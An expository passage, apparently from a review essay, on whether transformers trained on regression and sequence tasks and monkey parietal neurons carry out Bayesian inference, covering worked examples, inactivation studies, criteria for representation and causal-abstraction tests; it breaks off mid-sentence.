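Gradient descent starts from a guess and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces an error. Here the error is half of (2 − w)² + (3 − 2w)² + w², where the last term penalises large slopes and corresponds to the prior. With a step size of 0.1, each step adds 0.1 × (8 − 6w) to the guess w, which removes 60% of the remaining distance to 1.333.

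| Step | Closed form | Point by point | Variance, point by point | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.333 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | – | 1.333 | 0.167 | 1.12 |
| 3 | – | – | – | 1.248 |
| end | 1.333 | 1.333 | 0.167 | approaches 1.333 |

Only the point-by-point procedure needs a running variance, which determines how far the next example should move the slope. The closed form's denominator, 6, is the reciprocal of the final variance. Gradient descent never computes the variance. A network that also had to report its uncertainty would need the slope's final variance, 1/6, whichever procedure it used, because the predictive variance at x = 1 is 1 + 1/6.

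Transformers can in principle follow any of these routes. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reviews constructions that carry out gradient descent, a closed-form solution, and a Sherman–Morrison update, the many-variable version of adding one example at a time. A construction shows what a network could do with some setting of the weights, but training may produce a different setting. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) builds a network that uses layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step, to divide. The trained networks did not entirely match this construction, and the network from one training run may not have used layer normalisation to divide.

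### Two readings of in-context learning

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that a language model infers a latent concept shared by the examples in its prompt. Documents keep to a topic over long stretches, so a model has to learn to infer such concepts to predict them well. Xie and colleagues proved that in-context learning can arise this way when the training data are a mixture of hidden Markov models, even though prompts look different from training documents. On a small artificial dataset, both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, learned in context. Because the two types work very differently inside, this result fits a theory about what a network infers better than a theory about how it does so.

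A rival explanation, that transformers learn in context by gradient descent, appeared in 2022. According to *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), Akyürek and colleagues showed that transformers can implement gradient descent for linear regression, and von Oswald and colleagues argued that each layer performs one step of it. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) extended the idea to existing GPT models and real language tasks, and contrasted it with the Bayesian explanation. Other researchers soon disputed that large language models learn in context this way.

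In the regression, gradient descent on the penalised error approaches the posterior mean, so a network could make Bayesian predictions by running gradient descent. Both readings could then be correct, with "implicit Bayesian inference" describing the result and "gradient descent" describing one way to compute it. They conflict only if the Bayesian reading is also a claim about the steps the network takes, such as keeping a posterior and updating it after each example.

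### When the network has the wrong prior

Trained networks do not always reach the target that log loss sets. Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on regression tasks drawn from a finite list. Suppose the list contains only the slopes 0.5 and 1.5. The *memorising* solution is the posterior mean of an ideal observer who knows this, which is 1.45 for the examples above because 1.5 fits them much better than 0.5. The *generalising* solution instead uses the bell-shaped prior from which the researchers drew the list, and gives 1.333.

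Memorising is always optimal for the training data, but Raventós and colleagues found that networks switched to the generalising solution once the list of training slopes was long enough. They called this non-Bayesian in-context learning. The label is fair if "Bayesian" means using the prior that the training data actually followed. But the predictions are still close to a posterior under a broader prior, which makes this another case of the model indeterminacy problem that Lippl and colleagues describe. A plausible explanation for the switch is that ridge regression is easier for a network to learn than a procedure that compares thousands of stored slopes. The switch cannot confirm this explanation, because it was observed only in the networks' predictions.

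### Predictions in a wind tunnel

Agarwal and colleagues designed tasks, called "Bayesian wind tunnels", that have known posteriors and too many possibilities to memorise. In one, each sequence uses a new secret one-to-one code between 20 input symbols and 20 output symbols. In another, each sequence begins with the parameters of a new five-state hidden Markov model, and the network must track the state. A recall task tests whether the network can retrieve the partner of a symbol seen earlier. For the first two tasks, Agarwal and colleagues measured error as the average gap between the entropy of the network's predictions and the entropy of the exact predictions.

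| Network | Secret code: error in bits | Hidden Markov model: error in bits | Recall: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Plain feedforward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

Mamba, like an LSTM, carries a state from token to token, but Mamba can adjust what it keeps more flexibly based on its input. Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of three abilities: accumulating evidence, moving a belief forward as hidden states change, and retrieving items by content. The figures also depend on training. A transformer of about the same size, tuned for the hidden Markov task, had an error of only 0.000075 bits.

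Two different distributions can have the same entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the transformers' full predictions with the exact ones and found close agreement. That supports the functional claim, and they describe their result as a statement about the input-output function. They go further and argue from internal measurements that the transformer eliminates hypotheses layer by layer. For example, removing any one layer raised the error on the secret code more than tenfold. This shows that the layers matter, but removing a layer would also raise the error under many other procedures.

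The code task has a particularly simple alternative to applying Bayes' rule literally. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, and a literal Bayesian observer would give each a probability and discard those that conflict with the examples. After 17 pairs, six codes remain, and each of the three unused outputs has a probability of one third. A network could instead cross off every output it has seen and divide the probability equally among the rest. It would give the same answer at every step without representing any complete code. The transformer, Mamba and LSTM all came within about 0.01 bits of the ideal. Mamba and the LSTM have no attention layers, so the three networks cannot all rely on the same mechanism.

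### Changing the source

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, compared transformers with an ideal observer that knows how the training sequences are generated but not the parameters of the current sequence. They began with coins like those above. On coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, a network trained only on those two biases should do better than one trained on all biases equally. Bayes' rule gives an advantage of 2.290 bits over 256 tosses, and the measured advantage was 2.293 bits.

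They then changed the source after training. In one family of sequences, each of 64 labels stood for a pair of coordinates, and each coordinate followed its own random process. For the test, they shuffled the labels and gave the network no indication of the change. An observer that still interprets the labels in the old way can never fully recover, however long the sequence. Its predicted lasting extra loss was 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the ideal observer's extra loss was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309.

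This rules out some procedures, such as counting how often each label follows each other label, which the shuffle would not affect. A related test changed the rules for one or both coordinates partway through a sequence. The ideal observer's extra loss is twice as large when both change as when only one does. When both changed, the transformer's extra loss was 0.350 bits, against an expected 0.345. Feder and Urbanke point out that any predictor that treats the coordinates separately and symmetrically would show this doubling.

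All these experiments change the data but not the network, so they test predictions, though under much harder conditions than a comparison on training data. Feder and Urbanke acknowledge that agreement in loss does not show that the network computes a posterior. They suggest that attention could collect counts (two are enough for a coin of unknown bias) and that a later part of each layer could convert them into a forecast.

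### Recovering a belief from predictions

Like the hidden states in the previous section, two beliefs about a coin can give the same probabilities for the next toss but different ones for a sequence of tosses. Someone certain that the coin is fair gives heads a probability of 0.5, and so does someone who thinks its bias is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. But the first person expects two tosses to match 50% of the time, and the second expects 68%.

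In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) recover a whole posterior from a network's predictions. A Bayes-filtered transformer is trained on sequences made by drawing a task and then drawing data from it. They let the network continue a prompt many times, feeding each generated token back in, and calculate the bias that each completed sequence implies. If the network's predictions satisfy certain consistency conditions, these biases are samples from its implicit posterior. Starting from an empty prompt gives samples from its implicit prior.

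In a network trained on coins of every bias, the samples closely followed the exact prior. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, they also followed the exact posterior, which has a mean of 0.176. In networks trained on short lists of tasks, Aswadi and colleagues found similar agreement for urn draws and regression, and a less clear match for Markov chains. They also saw the switch that Raventós and colleagues had reported. For lists of intermediate length, networks first approached the generalising solution during training and later moved towards memorising.

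Aswadi and colleagues conclude from the coin result that the network encodes the prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. As a claim about procedure, this goes too far. A device could keep two counts and predict a one with probability

(ones + 1) / (ones + zeros + 2)

After the same prompt, this gives 6/34, or 0.176. If the device repeatedly fed its own predictions back in, its long-run averages would also follow the exact posterior, although the device never represents a distribution over biases. The method tests predictions over long stretches and supports an information claim about the network's outputs taken together. It can't distinguish between devices that would generate the same sequences.

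### Intermediate values

We could distinguish the procedures in the regression by the values they pass through. Another pair of examples, (2, 4) and (1, 0), has the same sums as before, Σx² = 5 and Σxy = 8, so the posterior mean is again 1.333. Gradient descent depends only on these sums, so it still gives 0, 0.8 and 1.12. The point-by-point procedure now gives 0, 1.6 and 1.333.

*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) derives a related requirement for networks that choose actions from past rewards. If such a network samples from a posterior, its choices should follow the same distribution for any two histories with the same sufficient statistic. Comparing its final choices for such histories tests its predictions but not its procedure, which one could test by comparing its internal computations.

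Fu and colleagues trained transformers on regression problems with several input variables, then fitted a new linear readout to each layer to see what the network would predict if it stopped there. They compared these predictions with the successive estimates of gradient descent and of *iterative Newton's method*, which refines an estimate of the matrix inverse used in the closed-form solution.

In the one-variable example, Newton's method approximates 1/6 by repeatedly replacing its estimate m with 2m − 6m². The estimates start at 0.1, and multiplying each by 8 gives slopes of 0.8, 1.12, 1.299 and 1.332. Gradient descent reaches the same slopes after one, two, four and eight steps.

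The layers' predictions followed Newton's method, with each middle layer advancing by about three iterations. Some layers individually made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps. The networks also performed well when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, which greatly slows gradient descent.

This is good evidence against plain gradient descent with one step per layer. It is weaker evidence for Newton's method, because Fu and colleagues cite later work in which a variant of gradient descent imitates it. They also chose each layer's readout and did not change anything inside the network, so the match is a correlation between two series of estimates. Most of their data had no noise, so enough examples determine the slopes exactly. The experiment therefore tests how the networks find a best estimate and provides little evidence about whether they represent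 uncertainty.

### Errors when depth is limited

A procedure that takes many steps should be less accurate in a network with few layers. In the example, two steps of gradient descent reach only 1.12, while two steps of the point-by-point route give the exact answer. With ten examples and two layers, a network that handled one example per layer would use only two of them. The comparison isn't conclusive, because training can tune the step size. With a step size of 1/6, gradient descent would reach the exact answer, 1.333, in one step, but only for prompts in which Σx² is 5.

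Feder and Urbanke tested networks on sequences that each hid which labels belonged to which pairs of coordinates, and found that the errors depended on network depth. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer networks had extra losses of 0.143 and 0.134 bits, close to the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian observer that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer networks reached about 0.040 bits, near the 0.038 bits of an observer that knows pairs exist. The shallow networks may have learned a simpler kind of inference, but the deeper ones also had more training.

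*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) works out when extra layers should help if the total information the examples can pass on is fixed. Extra layers should not help when the prior is bell-shaped. The variances in the regression above (1, 1/2 and 1/6) depend on the x values but not the y values, so the results from earlier layers don't change what later layers should measure.

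Their other prior is structured as a tree. The unknown is a list of 255 numbers, one for each branching point, and only the eight on the path to one of 256 end points differ from zero. The sign of each number on the path determines which branch comes next. A deep network can measure the number at the root, use its sign to choose the next number to measure, and continue down the tree. A one-layer network has to choose all its measurements in advance. With the settings Raj and Reddy used, noise should make one efficient fixed strategy fail after about 2.8 levels and the adaptive strategy fail after about 5.6.

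The trained networks behaved largely as the theory predicted. With the bell-shaped prior, deep and one-layer networks did about equally well. With the tree, the deep network beat the best fixed strategy that Raj and Reddy could find but did worse than the adaptive one. Comparing losses usually tests only a network's predictions, but this result is also evidence that the deep network did not choose every measurement in advance.

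Raj and Reddy then tested the procedure directly. While the network processed examples from one end point, they recorded the internal settings that determine what each layer measures. They inserted these settings while the network processed examples from another end point. The error rose sharply if the two paths split near the root and the insertion began in an early layer. It changed little if the paths split late or the insertion began late. An adaptive search would produce this pattern.

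This supports a mechanistic claim that the network builds a summary of the task and uses it to choose what to extract next. It doesn't show that the network multiplies a prior by a likelihood. The main experiments used a transformer designed to fit the theory, with a separate internal state and one number passed on per layer. Raj and Reddy repeated the insertion test in a more conventional transformer.

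### Inputs outside the training range

Procedures that give the same results on familiar inputs can give different results on unfamiliar ones. Suppose a network has learned gradient descent with a fixed step of 0.1, and we double the values of x, making the examples (2, 2) and (4, 3). The posterior mean is 16/21, or 0.762, and the closed form and the point-by-point route both still give this value. Gradient descent gives 1.6, −0.16 and 1.776 in its first three steps, moving farther from the posterior mean each time.

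Agarwal and colleagues compared two transformers in this way on the hidden Markov task, one trained normally and the other trained without attention in its top two layers. At the training length of 20 observations, both had small errors, 0.000075 bits for the normal transformer and 0.0016 bits for the other. At 50 observations, the errors were 0.029 and 1.79 bits, so the networks had evidently learned different procedures.

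Agarwal and colleagues also take the normal network's smooth rise in error as strong evidence of a recursive algorithm, one that applies the same update at every position. But the network had only nine layers, too few to carry out 50 updates strictly one after another. In most hidden Markov models with randomly drawn parameters, old observations soon stop mattering, so a procedure that used only recent tokens could also extrapolate well.

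A network's departures from Bayesian predictions can also follow a pattern. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a transformer that came very close to the Bayes estimator under its training conditions. On longer inputs, it behaved as if it used an *α-posterior*, in which the likelihood is raised to a power α before being multiplied by the prior. With α = 1/2, every example in the regression would count as half an example, and the slope would be 4/3.5, or 1.143. Such a pattern narrows down which function the network computes, but several procedures could compute that function.

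When Aswadi and colleagues gave a regression network a prompt unlike its training data, the recovered posterior matched neither the memorising nor the generalising solution. They could not tell whether the network had departed from both solutions or their method of recovering the posterior had failed.

Success on new combinations is easier to interpret. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, trained 45 tiny transformers on three sets of symbols. In each set, a cause with two possible values influenced two effects, and each effect matched the cause with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the set. The cause and its effects appeared in random order, and when both effects came first, the network had to infer the cause from them. If the probability of a match is 0.8, each effect shifts the log-odds by 1.386, so two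 matching effects make the corresponding cause 94.1% likely, while two conflicting effects cancel out.

Mohammadpour and Franke removed this inference from each network's training for one set of symbols. A separate look-up table for each set would have had no entry for the missing cases. The networks' error on these cases was about ten times their overall error but far below that of a random baseline, which suggests that the networks had learned a way of combining evidence that all three sets shared. Mohammadpour and Franke also found a direction in the activity after the attention step that reflected which value of the cause the evidence favoured. Changing the networks' internal representations shifted their predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

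## Does the rest of the system have to use the signal?

A signal can match a posterior perfectly and still have no effect on what the system does. In the Mess3 network described earlier, Emneby and colleagues found a probe that read the beliefs almost exactly from activity that hardly influenced the output. Many philosophers would deny that such activity represents anything for the network. Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about one of the best-known signals in the monkey brain.

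### Information, use and error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) collects three conditions, widely endorsed by philosophers of cognitive science, for a pattern of activity to represent a property of the input. The pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can, in principle, misrepresent the property. Harding treats these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

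Suppose someone glues a thermometer to a machine whose cooling fan runs on a timer. The reading carries information about the motor's temperature, as smoke carries information about fire (both examples are from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024)). But nothing in the machine responds to the reading, and the fan would run the same way if the thermometer fell off. If an engineer wires the thermometer to the fan, so that a higher reading speeds it up, the machine uses the information. If the thermometer then shows 40°C when the motor is at 90°C, the fan slows down and the motor overheats.

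Harding turns each condition into a test. To test for information, the researcher checks whether a trained probe can predict the property from the activity on new inputs. To test for use, the researcher removes the information about the property, leaves everything else in the activity unchanged, and checks whether performance gets worse. To test for error, the researcher finds an input on which the activity is wrong and checks whether correcting the activity improves performance. Nobody knows exactly how the later stages read the activity, so Harding proposes using probes that could plausibly stand in for them, such as linear probes if the later stages are linear.

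A posterior can be correct even when it favors the wrong answer. In the first section's task, a measurement of 0.8 makes the posterior for +1 equal to 0.832, even on trials when the stimulus was −1. The multiplier with the wrong noise level returns 0.917, which is not the correct posterior. Correcting this figure might not help on a particular trial, but it would improve the system's bets over many trials.

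Some philosophers omit the third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out because representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers it redundant for its purposes but keeps a condition about use.

### A running total in parietal cortex

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) contains many neurons that fire persistently while a monkey plans to look at a particular place. Yang and Shadlen (2007), in *Probabilistic reasoning by neurons*, asked whether these neurons add up evidence. They trained two monkeys to watch four shapes appear at half-second intervals and then look at a red or a green target. The shapes came at random from a set of ten, of which eight had weights of ±0.3, ±0.5, ±0.7 or ±0.9 and two practically guaranteed a reward at one target.

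The four weights added up to the base-10 logarithm of the odds that red would bring the reward. For example, weights of 0.9, −0.3, 0.5 and −0.7 add up to 0.4, which gives odds of about 2.5 to 1 for red, or a 71.5% chance. The shapes could form 715 combinations, which made memorising them impractical. By the time recording began, one monkey chose the better target on more than 85% of trials and the other on about 75%.

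Yang and Shadlen recorded 64 LIP neurons, placing one of the two targets in the part of the visual field to which each neuron responded. The average firing rate rose linearly with the accumulated log likelihood ratio in favour of that target. After each of the last three shapes, the rate was about 2.5 spikes per second higher for every tenfold increase in the odds.

This looked like a direct view of the decision variable. The signal had the right units, since it followed a logarithm that changes by addition, and it changed with each new shape, well before the monkey could respond. The same shapes raised or lowered the firing rate depending on which target was in the neuron's field, so the neurons were not just responding to particular shapes. The relation also remained after Yang and Shadlen subtracted the average rate for the monkey's eventual choice. The neurons also reflected mistakes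 in the weights each monkey had learned, as expected of a signal that can misrepresent the evidence. *The Role of the Lateral Intraparietal Area* (Huk, Katz and Yates, 2017) describes how recordings from LIP and theories of decision-making had come to shape each other.

The recordings are good evidence for an approximate information claim. Yang and Shadlen acknowledged that other quantities would have given similar results, such as a sum that gave each shape a fixed weight regardless of its position in the sequence. They also found that random variation in a neuron's firing was correlated with variation in the monkey's choices. One extra spike per second was equivalent to about 0.1 on the scale of the weights. This correlation would appear if the choice depended on LIP, but also if LIP and the choice both depended on another area.

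### Silencing the neurons

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, tested the dependence by switching neurons off. Two monkeys judged which way a pattern was moving and answered with an eye movement. The researchers compared LIP with the middle temporal area (MT), a sensory area that responds to visual motion. They first measured *choice probability*, which is how well a neuron's firing predicts the monkey's choice when the stimulus is identical (0.5 is chance). They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into one area at a time.

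| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Mean choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Inactivation sessions | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

The area more strongly related to choices therefore seemed to matter far less for making them. The drug had clearly worked in LIP. Electrode recordings confirmed that the neurons were silent, and when the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets, they looked towards the side opposite the silenced area about 9% less often. But the result does not rule out a small contribution to motion judgements, because the reported test statistic implies that the data are compatible with a loss of sensitivity of up to roughly 9%.

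Katz and colleagues also looked for signs that other areas were compensating. Performance did not change systematically during or across sessions. In six more sessions, they put both targets on the side served by the silenced area to reduce any help from the other hemisphere. They again found no clear deficit.

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In three monkeys, they silenced the tissue with the drug muscimol. In the fourth, they used a virus to add a receptor that silences neurons when the animal receives the drug clozapine.

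In the first 100 trials after inactivation, all four monkeys chose the target opposite the silenced hemisphere less often. In the sessions with a clear bias, they initially chose correctly on about 60% of trials when that target was the right answer, and on 80% to 100% when the other target was. In most sessions the bias had almost disappeared by 500 trials, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias also weakened from one session to the next. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that unaffected parts of the brain took over, both within a few hundred trials and over several days.

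They suspect that the earlier experiment silenced too few of the relevant neurons, which would make the effects weaker and compensation faster. They also suggest that its conspicuous moving patterns gave monkeys little reason to accumulate evidence over time. Both explanations are reasonable, but they don't fully account for what Katz and colleagues found. In 13 of their 21 LIP sessions, Katz and colleagues tracked performance while the drug was still going in and saw no temporary deficit. They also found no disruption in two sessions with the standard moving dots.

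The bias is difficult to interpret. If an observer in the first section's task subtracts 1 from the log-odds before choosing, it will be right on 69% of trials when the stimulus is +1 and on 93% when it is −1, which resembles the monkeys' early results. The subtraction could reflect lost evidence for +1, a lower prior for +1 or a reluctance to give that answer. Jeurissen and colleagues compare the effect to a change in prior probability or value. They argue that silencing one hemisphere should produce a bias, since LIP in the other hemisphere still has the evidence for both answers.

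Two of the monkeys also chose between pieces of fruit on either side of the mouth, and at the end of the session they still strongly preferred the piece on the unaffected side. So the drug had caused a more general neglect of one side of space, which the monkeys had overcome only in the trained task. Harding's test for use requires the rest of the activity to stay the same, whereas muscimol removes everything the silenced neurons carry, including plans for eye movements. The experiment is good evidence that these decisions normally depend on LIP, but weaker evidence that they depend on its log likelihood ratio.

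Later work suggests that the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements, may use the signal. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, researchers silenced part of the colliculus in monkeys. Based on a model fitted to their choices and response times, the monkeys then needed an estimated 31.9% more accumulated evidence to choose the affected target. This fits the idea that the colliculus detects when the evidence has reached a threshold, though the accumulated evidence could reach it from areas other than LIP.

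### Ramps and steps

Most of these recordings are averages over many trials. In the moving-dots task, the average firing rate in LIP climbs steadily, and more steeply when the motion is stronger. An ideal observer's running total does the same. But an average can climb steadily even if no single trial does. For example, a neuron could jump once on each trial from 20 to 40 spikes per second, at a time that varies from trial to trial.

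| Time (ms) | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 250 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| 500 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 750 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 35 |
| 1000 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If stronger motion made the jumps come earlier, the average would also climb faster. The average could follow the normative variable closely even though, on any one trial, the neuron showed only whether it had jumped.

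Latimer and colleagues claimed in 2015 that the firing rates of LIP neurons change in a single step during a decision. They fitted two models to the spikes on individual trials, one with gradual, noisy accumulation and one with a single step. The step model described about three quarters of the choice-selective neurons better. Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making"*, objected that the analysis relied on unsupported assumptions about when accumulation takes place, and that accumulation models explain the existing data better. Latimer, Yates and colleagues, in their *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"*, answered that the criticisms concerned extrapolations they had not made.

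Yang and Shadlen had considered a related possibility in the shapes task, that a neuron switches between a high and a low rate as the monkey changes its mind. Such switching would make firing more variable. If spike counts have a variance about equal to their mean, trials with a steady average of 20 spikes have a variance of 20, whereas an equal mixture of trials averaging 10 and 30 has a variance of 120. The measured variances ruled out a mixture of two extreme states while the shapes were appearing. This result can't settle the dispute about moving dots, because the evidence from the shapes arrives in four separate pieces and even an ideal observer's total would jump with each one.

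It also matters whether neurons step together. If the four columns in the table were four neurons on the same trial, a later area could average them to get a graded signal, unless all the neurons jumped at once. Recording many neurons simultaneously can distinguish these cases. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* reports such recordings from LIP. According to the journal's assessment, there is convincing evidence that activity across the population follows an accumulating decision variable on single trials. This answers the averaging objection for the population, even if some individual neurons step. It also strengthens the information claim, because a later area has to work with one trial at a time.

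### What a failed inactivation shows

Suppose two areas both carry the log-odds from the first section, 2d, and a later stage averages them and chooses by the sign. For d = 0.8, both signals are 1.6. If an experimenter silences one area, setting its signal to 0, the average falls to 0.8 and the answer is still +1. Silencing either area never changes the choice, because halving a number does not change its sign. The system uses both signals on every trial, and silencing one would lower its confidence, but an experiment that measured only choices would miss this effect.

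When inactivating an area doesn't impair performance on a task, the result therefore shows that the animal can do the task without that area. As Jeurissen and colleagues put it, "causation does not imply necessity". Other areas could plausibly act as a backup. According to *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates*, when monkeys chose a target on the affected side after LIP inactivation, several frontal and parieto-temporal areas in both hemispheres became more active.

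Experiments in rodents also suggest that several areas contribute to these decisions. In *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015) silenced a frontal and a parietal area that both have signals related to accumulated evidence. According to Katz and colleagues' summary, silencing the parietal area did not affect decisions. *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex* reports that silencing different cortical areas in mice weakened the influence of evidence from different periods.

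But compensation can't explain away every negative result, or no experiment could count against the claim that an area is used. Jeurissen and colleagues have direct support for compensation because they saw a deficit appear and then fade. Without evidence like this, the sensible conclusion from a null result is that the area is unnecessary and that its use is unproven.

Changing a signal can reveal that the system uses it even when removing it does not. If the experimenter sets one of the two areas to −4, the average becomes −1.2 and the answer changes to −1. Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen tried something similar in 2006 by electrically stimulating LIP neurons that responded to one of the targets. The monkeys chose that target slightly more often, and their response times changed as expected if the firing rates represented the decision variable. Katz and colleagues object that stimulation also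 activates connected areas. A stricter experiment would change the firing by an amount that normally corresponds to a known amount of evidence and check whether choices shift as much as that evidence would shift them.

A successful inactivation can also mislead. Covering a monkey's eyes would abolish its sensitivity to motion, but the eyes do not contain a log likelihood ratio. Similarly, the large effect of inactivating MT shows that the task depends on motion signals from that area, but does not show which area turns them into a posterior. The orbitofrontal experiment on rats was more specific, because silencing the area disrupted the relation between waiting and confidence without making choices less accurate.

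### Does computing require use?

The example of the thermometer on the timer-driven machine suggests that a signal represents something only if the rest of the system uses it. Geiger and colleagues similarly hold that what an internal state represents depends on its causal role, including its effects on later stages. If nothing in the brain responded to the running total in LIP, only the researchers could learn anything from it.

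Computing a signal, at least as a functional claim, doesn't require the rest of the system to use it. A calculator that displays 4 after someone enters 2 + 2 has computed the sum even if nobody looks at the display. Similarly, LIP could compute the log likelihood ratio from the shapes even if no later area used the result. But LIP would have to produce the total itself, because an area that receives a finished total from elsewhere only passes it on.

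Yang and Shadlen did not know whether LIP converts shapes into evidence or only holds the result. *Evidence accumulation occurs locally in the parietal cortex* addresses this with a task in which each shape had a weight and its colour indicated the target to which the weight applied. LIP neurons reflected the weight itself, but this response had faded about a second after the shape appeared. An area that computes the evidence from weight and colour would need the weight, so this finding supports local computation. However, the neurons might only be receiving a copy of the weight while another area computes the evidence.

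A mechanistic claim about how the monkey decides again requires that the rest of the system use the signal. If adding log likelihood ratios in LIP is a step in the monkey's decision procedure, the total has to affect later steps. A parietal area could compute the ratio exactly while the monkey makes its choices from a total that another area computed independently.

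## When do interventions show that a network implements an algorithm?

Stimulating LIP changes the monkey's running total imprecisely, but researchers can set any internal value in an artificial network exactly and observe the effects. They still have to decide which internal values count as the prior, the evidence and the sum of the two, and if they have enough freedom in that decision, almost any system passes the test.

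### A stone that applies Bayes' rule

Philosophers faced this problem long before researchers could inspect trained networks. Geiger and colleagues describe Hilary Putnam's 1967 view that a physical system runs a program if we can pair its states with the program's states so that the two sequences match. Putnam himself in 1988, and John Searle in 1992, argued that this condition is very easy to meet.

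A stone warms in the sun from 20.1 to 20.4 degrees. We can pair 20.1 with "the prior log-odds are 0", 20.2 with "the evidence is 1.6", 20.3 with "the sum is 1.6" and 20.4 with "the answer is 0.832". Under this pairing, the stone goes through the steps of Bayes' rule in the right order, and under a different pairing it would run any other four-step program. Philosophers call arguments of this kind *triviality arguments*. If every object implements every computation, we learn nothing about a brain by saying that it implements one.

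David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that the pairing has to preserve causal structure. He required the system to have separate parts that match the components of the program's state, and the causal relations between those parts to match the program's rules. One part would have to hold the prior and another the evidence, and changing the first part alone would have to change the sum. A stone with one temperature has no such parts, and its pairing covers only a single run, so it leaves open what would have happened with a different prior.

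### Same or different

Geiger and colleagues make this idea precise by writing both the system and the algorithm as *causal models*. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a chosen value and leaves the other rules unchanged.

A task that psychologists use to test abstract thought illustrates the account. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" for two diamonds followed by two smiling faces, and also for two different shapes followed by two different faces. It is "no" for two different shapes followed by two identical faces. The proposed algorithm is a small circuit in which the variable B₁ records whether the objects in the first pair match, B₂ records the same for the second pair, and the output is "yes" if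 B₁ and B₂ agree.

Geiger and colleagues also give a small hand-built network that runs this circuit on four numbers. Two neurons in its first layer together hold the size of the difference within the first pair, a, and two others hold the size of the difference within the second pair, b. The output is

|a − b| − 0.99 × (a + b)

with negative results replaced by zero, and an output of zero means "yes". For the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, a is 0 and b is 1, so the output is 0.01 and the answer is "no".

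Now run the network on an input whose second pair match, copy the values of the two neurons for that pair, and paste them into the first run. Then b becomes 0, the output becomes 0, and the answer changes to "yes". The circuit gives the same answer if we change B₂ from "different" to "same". This is an *interchange intervention*, which replaces part of a system's activity with the value it takes on another input. The circuit is a *causal abstraction* of the network if interventions on the two always agree:

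translation of (network after intervention) = algorithm after the matching intervention

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone does not establish where in the network each variable of the algorithm is. A *constructive* abstraction specifies this by assigning each variable its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups. The hand-built network meets this stricter standard for inputs of 0 and 1.

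### A prior from another run

The same test works for Bayes' rule. Suppose that on each trial of the moving-dots task, a cue sets the prior and the observer then gets a measurement, d. The proposed algorithm adds the prior log-odds to the evidence, 2d, and turns the sum into a probability.

| | Prior log-odds | Evidence | Sum | Probability of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.832 |
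| Run B | −1 | −0.6 | −1.6 | 0.168 |
| Run A with B's prior | −1 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.646 |

If the system implements the algorithm, it has a place where replacing run A's value with run B's produces 0.646. The multiplier from the first section also has such a place, although it stores probabilities there, 0.5 in run A and 0.269 in run B. The experimenter can copy the value without knowing its scale.

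The two runs need different measurements. If d were 0.8 in both, run B's sum would be 0.6, and pasting in the whole sum would also give 0.646. The experimenter could mistake the place that holds the sum for the place that holds the prior.

A system that uses a lookup table may have no place where the swap works. With two cues and 81 measurements, the table has 162 rows. Suppose the rows are in random order, and run A's cue and measurement lead to row 17 while run B's lead to row 140. Replacing 17 with 140 in run A gives 0.168, the same answer as run B. No digit of the row number represents the prior alone, so copying a digit from run B can't transfer B's prior without its measurement.

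The experimenter could still swap the cue before it reaches the table, but that only changes the input, so every system that gives correct answers would pass. The test is informative further inside, where the system has already begun to process the cue and the measurement together.

### Re-describing the variables

Trained networks rarely give each variable its own neurons. Suppose two neurons, u and v, carry the prior log-odds, p, and the evidence, e, in mixed form:

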